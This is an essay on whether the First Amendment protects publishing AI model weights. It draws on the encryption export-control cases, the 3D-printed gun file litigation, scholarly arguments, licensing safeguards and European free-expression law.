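Severe penalties for publishing a model may conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, American lawmakers will find it harder to license releases or prosecute releasers. The amendment restrains only the government, so Hugging Face can delete a model under its own rules either way. But officials can't coerce a host or payment firm into suppressing speech for them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024. Limits on chips should be safer on this count because hardware falls outside the amendment, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025).

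Courts have not settled whether weights are speech. Judges would probably start from earlier cases about software, the first of which concerned encryption.

### PGP and the export controls on encryption

In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. By his own account he missed five mortgage payments while writing it. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence carried up to ten years in prison. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had broken this law. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

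The investigation didn't stop people from copying PGP. Volunteers outside the United States helped write version 2.0 and released it from Europe and New Zealand in 1992. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code as a book, which officials could less easily treat as a weapon. Under rules issued in 1996, printed source code generally needed no licence, but the same text on a floppy disk did (Fletcher 1999, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*). In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed pages to rebuild a later version of PGP.

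The controls had more effect on companies, which had foreign customers and were easy to locate. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit encryption keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 a researcher in France used idle computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching all 128-bit keys would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long as searching all 40-bit keys. Many Americans also used the weak version, because they had to confirm they were eligible before downloading the strong one.

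American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the government let them export most retail encryption products after a single review. Anyone could also post publicly available encryption source code after notifying the government. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys that the earlier export rules had required, which let attackers break supposedly secure connections.

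The controls therefore did not stop a free program from spreading, but they slowed the use of strong encryption in commercial products for several years. Similar controls on weights might keep a dangerous model out of easy-to-use paid services, but they would also hinder companies that wanted to use it for defence.

### What the courts decided about code

Two academics challenged the encryption rules in court. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had developed as a doctoral student. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, for instructions in English and for his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he sued. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In a third case, film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted DeCSS,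 a program that decrypts DVDs.

The rulings distinguish source code, which people write and can read, from object code, which a computer runs. Each federal appeals court binds only the lower courts in its own region.

| Ruling | Files | What the court held | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Encryption source code | Cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and the export licence was an unlawful restraint on it | Withdrawn |
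| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Encryption source code | The First Amendment protects source code, but a court must also weigh what the code does | Binding in its region |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | DeCSS, as source and object code | The amendment covers code that programmers share with each other, but the government may restrict what the program does | Binding in its region |
| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Files for 3D-printed guns | The amendment covers code only if the person claiming protection shows that its use is expressive | Binding in its region; appeal pending |

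In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the judges decided by two votes to one that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, for instance to let colleagues check their work. They expressed no opinion on object code. The decision was therefore narrower than its common summary, "code is speech". The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999), but the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules and let Bernstein publish. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

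The court accepted that DeCSS could communicate something, but Corley still lost because the law he had broken applied to the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which the judges did not regard as speech. They also upheld an order against linking to copies on other sites. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem, and the program remained easy to find.

An Oslo court acquitted Jon Johansen, the Norwegian teenager who helped write DeCSS, in January 2003, and an appeals court did the same that December. The judges relied on ordinary criminal law rather than free speech. They held that people who buy a DVD are entitled to watch it, and found no proof that anyone had used the program on pirated films. American courts had already banned the program's distribution.

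### Files for 3D-printed guns

In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded about 100,000 copies in two days, before the State Department used its arms-export rules to have the files removed. The department settled a lawsuit over the removal in 2018, and several states then tried to stop publication themselves. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed has since screened visitors to its website and refused files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

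The company lost its challenge to the New Jersey law on 12 February 2026. Writing for a unanimous court, Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the argument that the First Amendment covers all code. A bank robbery shows onlookers how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free-speech right to commit one. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the court's new approach as a test with five factors:

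- the technical form of the code, such as source or object code;
- how people use it in practice;
- who is communicating with whom, for example one programmer with another or a person with a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court didn't decide whether gun files pass this test. Defense Distributed had not explained what each kind of file did or expressed, and it declined a chance to add this. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code. The ruling helps hobbyists less, because gathering technical evidence for a constitutional case is expensive.

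The judges also rejected a claim that the New Jersey law was too vague. Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question that a jury can answer. Legislators could define dangerous weights by function too, but they would need narrower wording because a capable language model, unlike a gun file, "may be used" for fraud, medical research and homework.

In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that it is expressive. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first declined to respond, the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not yet said whether it would take the case.

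### Expression or a working tool

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and see an idea in them. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

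Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, which people write, read and discuss. Their comparison of weights to object code supports their argument less than they suggest, because *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is protected, and *Corley* held that the amendment covers it when programmers share it with each other.

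Others think the First Amendment protects much more. The Abundance Institute argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that it limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on AI companies' right to make editorial choices, which they do when they select training data and design safeguards. By the second argument, a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards because they believe adults should get straight answers is also making an editorial choice.

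Barthold's argument is mainly about what models produce, but a government could restrict the distribution of weights and still let people use the same model through a company's website. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but notes that most people never need the weights. A hospital with confidential records is more likely to need them. Courts haven't resolved whether outputs are speech either. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call them speech, and the case then settled.

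Under the Third Circuit's factors, protection would probably depend on who releases the weights and why. A university group that publishes weights with a paper so that colleagues can check its results is communicating with other researchers, much as Bernstein was. Someone who posts a safeguard-stripped model with only instructions for running it has a much weaker claim. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would apply if a protester published weights to object to AI regulation, but that the government could still restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to its message.

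Rozenshtein's view fits most releases better than Barthold's, since people generally download weights to run them. But some researchers study the weights themselves to learn how models work, so not all weights are merely tools.

### How strictly a court would judge a restriction

If the First Amendment covers a release, the outcome depends on what the restriction targets. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets particular ideas or subjects. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at something other than content, such as what a program does. The interest then need only be important, and the rule need not be the least restrictive available.

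*Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny, which would favour a law against weights that can break into computers on their own. A rule about biological weapons is harder to classify. If testers judge a model by whether it writes out dangerous instructions, a court might decide that the rule targets content. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to contain rules of both kinds.

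They think the government could satisfy even strict scrutiny for biological risks. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. The comparison is weaker for open weights because that ruling concerned help given to known terrorist groups, which the Court distinguished from speech that people produce independently. A hobbyist who uploads a model for everyone has no such connection.

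If people can download an equally capable model from a foreign website, the government will struggle to show in court that banning one American's copy protects anyone.

Congress might also have to write a narrower offence than Britain's ban on child-abuse image generators. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images that only appeared to show children, partly because no real child was abused to make them. The First Amendment does not protect obscene images, so an American offence would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it covered only models made to produce obscene images or sexual images of real children.

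### Requiring a licence before publication

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone hears it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

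In 1979, a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, finding that the government had met this standard. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The order has little value as a precedent, and it failed to keep the secret. Mark and Scher add that officials had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas they might have to rely on predictions to defend a ban on AI research.

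A licensing scheme can survive a First Amendment challenge if it limits officials' discretion. Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* found that the encryption rules fell far short. The third column below gives one way to design a better licence for weights.

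| Safeguard | Encryption licence in the 1990s | Possible licence for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials decided whether an export fitted US security and foreign policy interests | The law names the tests and the results that justify refusal |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred the case to the President | The releaser may publish if the agency misses a fixed deadline |
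| Access to a court | No judicial review of the final decision | A judge can quickly overturn a refusal |

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment safeguards even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court that later decides weights are speech could strike down the whole scheme if Congress has omitted the safeguards, while including them unnecessarily would add some delay and paperwork. The safeguards would also protect releasers who couldn't afford a long fight with a regulator.

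People could object that procedural safeguards for licensing are too strict, or that they are not enough. Rozenshtein sees no reason to presume that distributing weights is protected, and on that view Congress could give an agency more freedom to act quickly. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure may already be too slow for AI. A strict deadline could also force an agency to approve a model before it understood the risks. But if Barthold is right, even good procedures might not make a licensing requirement constitutional if it depends on what a model can write.

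Examiners could not decide applications promptly if everyone who publishes a model needed a licence. Even if only 1% of the models on Hugging Face needed one and each took an examiner one day, clearing the backlog would take 130 examiners a year. Licensing is more practical for the few base models with the most dangerous abilities.

Some supporters of AI companies want courts to rule on this question soon. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Dean Ball asked which cases would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Ball as adding that supporters needed to move beyond the slogan "code is speech".

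### Punishing publication afterwards

A law that punishes a release afterwards avoids the presumption against prior restraints, although it must still satisfy the First Amendment if weights are speech. Hobbyists can publish without asking permission, and a court can judge what happened. A licensing official has to predict the harm and may delay thousands of harmless models to stop one dangerous release.

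American law therefore favours punishment after release, even where it does the least good because the releaser is penniless or anonymous. A duty to test very capable models before release would take effect earlier without requiring anyone to get permission to publish. Requiring releasers to publish the results as well could raise a separate dispute about whether the government may compel speech.

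### Free expression in Europe

European judges mostly consider whether a restriction is proportionate, and spend less time on whether something counts as speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and Norway as well as the EU's member states, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. It also allows restrictions that have a clear legal basis, serve a listed aim such as preventing crime, and are "necessary in a democratic society".

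In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights considered the convictions of two men who had helped run The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. It accepted that running the site was a form of expression but found their prison sentences and damages justified because they had helped people infringe copyright. A court could similarly accept that releasing model weights is a form of expression and still uphold a penalty for it.

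The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't prohibit prior restraints, though its court examines them closely. A European government would therefore have more room than Congress to require a licence for dangerous models. Its penalties would still have to be proportionate, which should protect a student who made an honest mistake more than someone who deliberately built an abuse tool.

### Evidence that legal threats discourage lawful research

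The encryption controls discouraged some academic work that the government never prosecuted. In a statement for Bernstein's lawsuit, Junger said he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. Junger had an interest in saying this because he was also suing the government, but such fears were reasonable because the State Department had claimed authority over Bernstein's paper.

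A better-documented case followed in 2001, after the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues had defeated several methods of marking digital music to prevent copying. The record industry warned that they could face legal action, and they withdrew their paper from a conference that April. The industry later said it had never intended to sue, and the researchers presented the work in August. The threat delayed the presentation by about four months, though no court ever found the research unlawful.

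In a 2016 survey for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of security researchers cited possible legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey did not measure how much research they abandoned, but fear of legal action can leave flaws unrepaired.

Dias and colleagues (2010) measured research output after the United States tightened its rules on dangerous germs in 2001 and 2002. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew, helped by a large increase in funding, but papers per million dollars fell to between a fifth and a half of the earlier level. The rules may not have caused the whole decline, since extra funding often produces smaller returns. A well-funded university might absorb a similar rise in costs for AI research, but a volunteer group probably could not.

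Governments can reduce researchers' fear of prosecution without legalising harmful releases. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. A similar written policy for people who publish weights so that others can study a model's flaws would cost almost nothing, though it would not stop private companies from suing.
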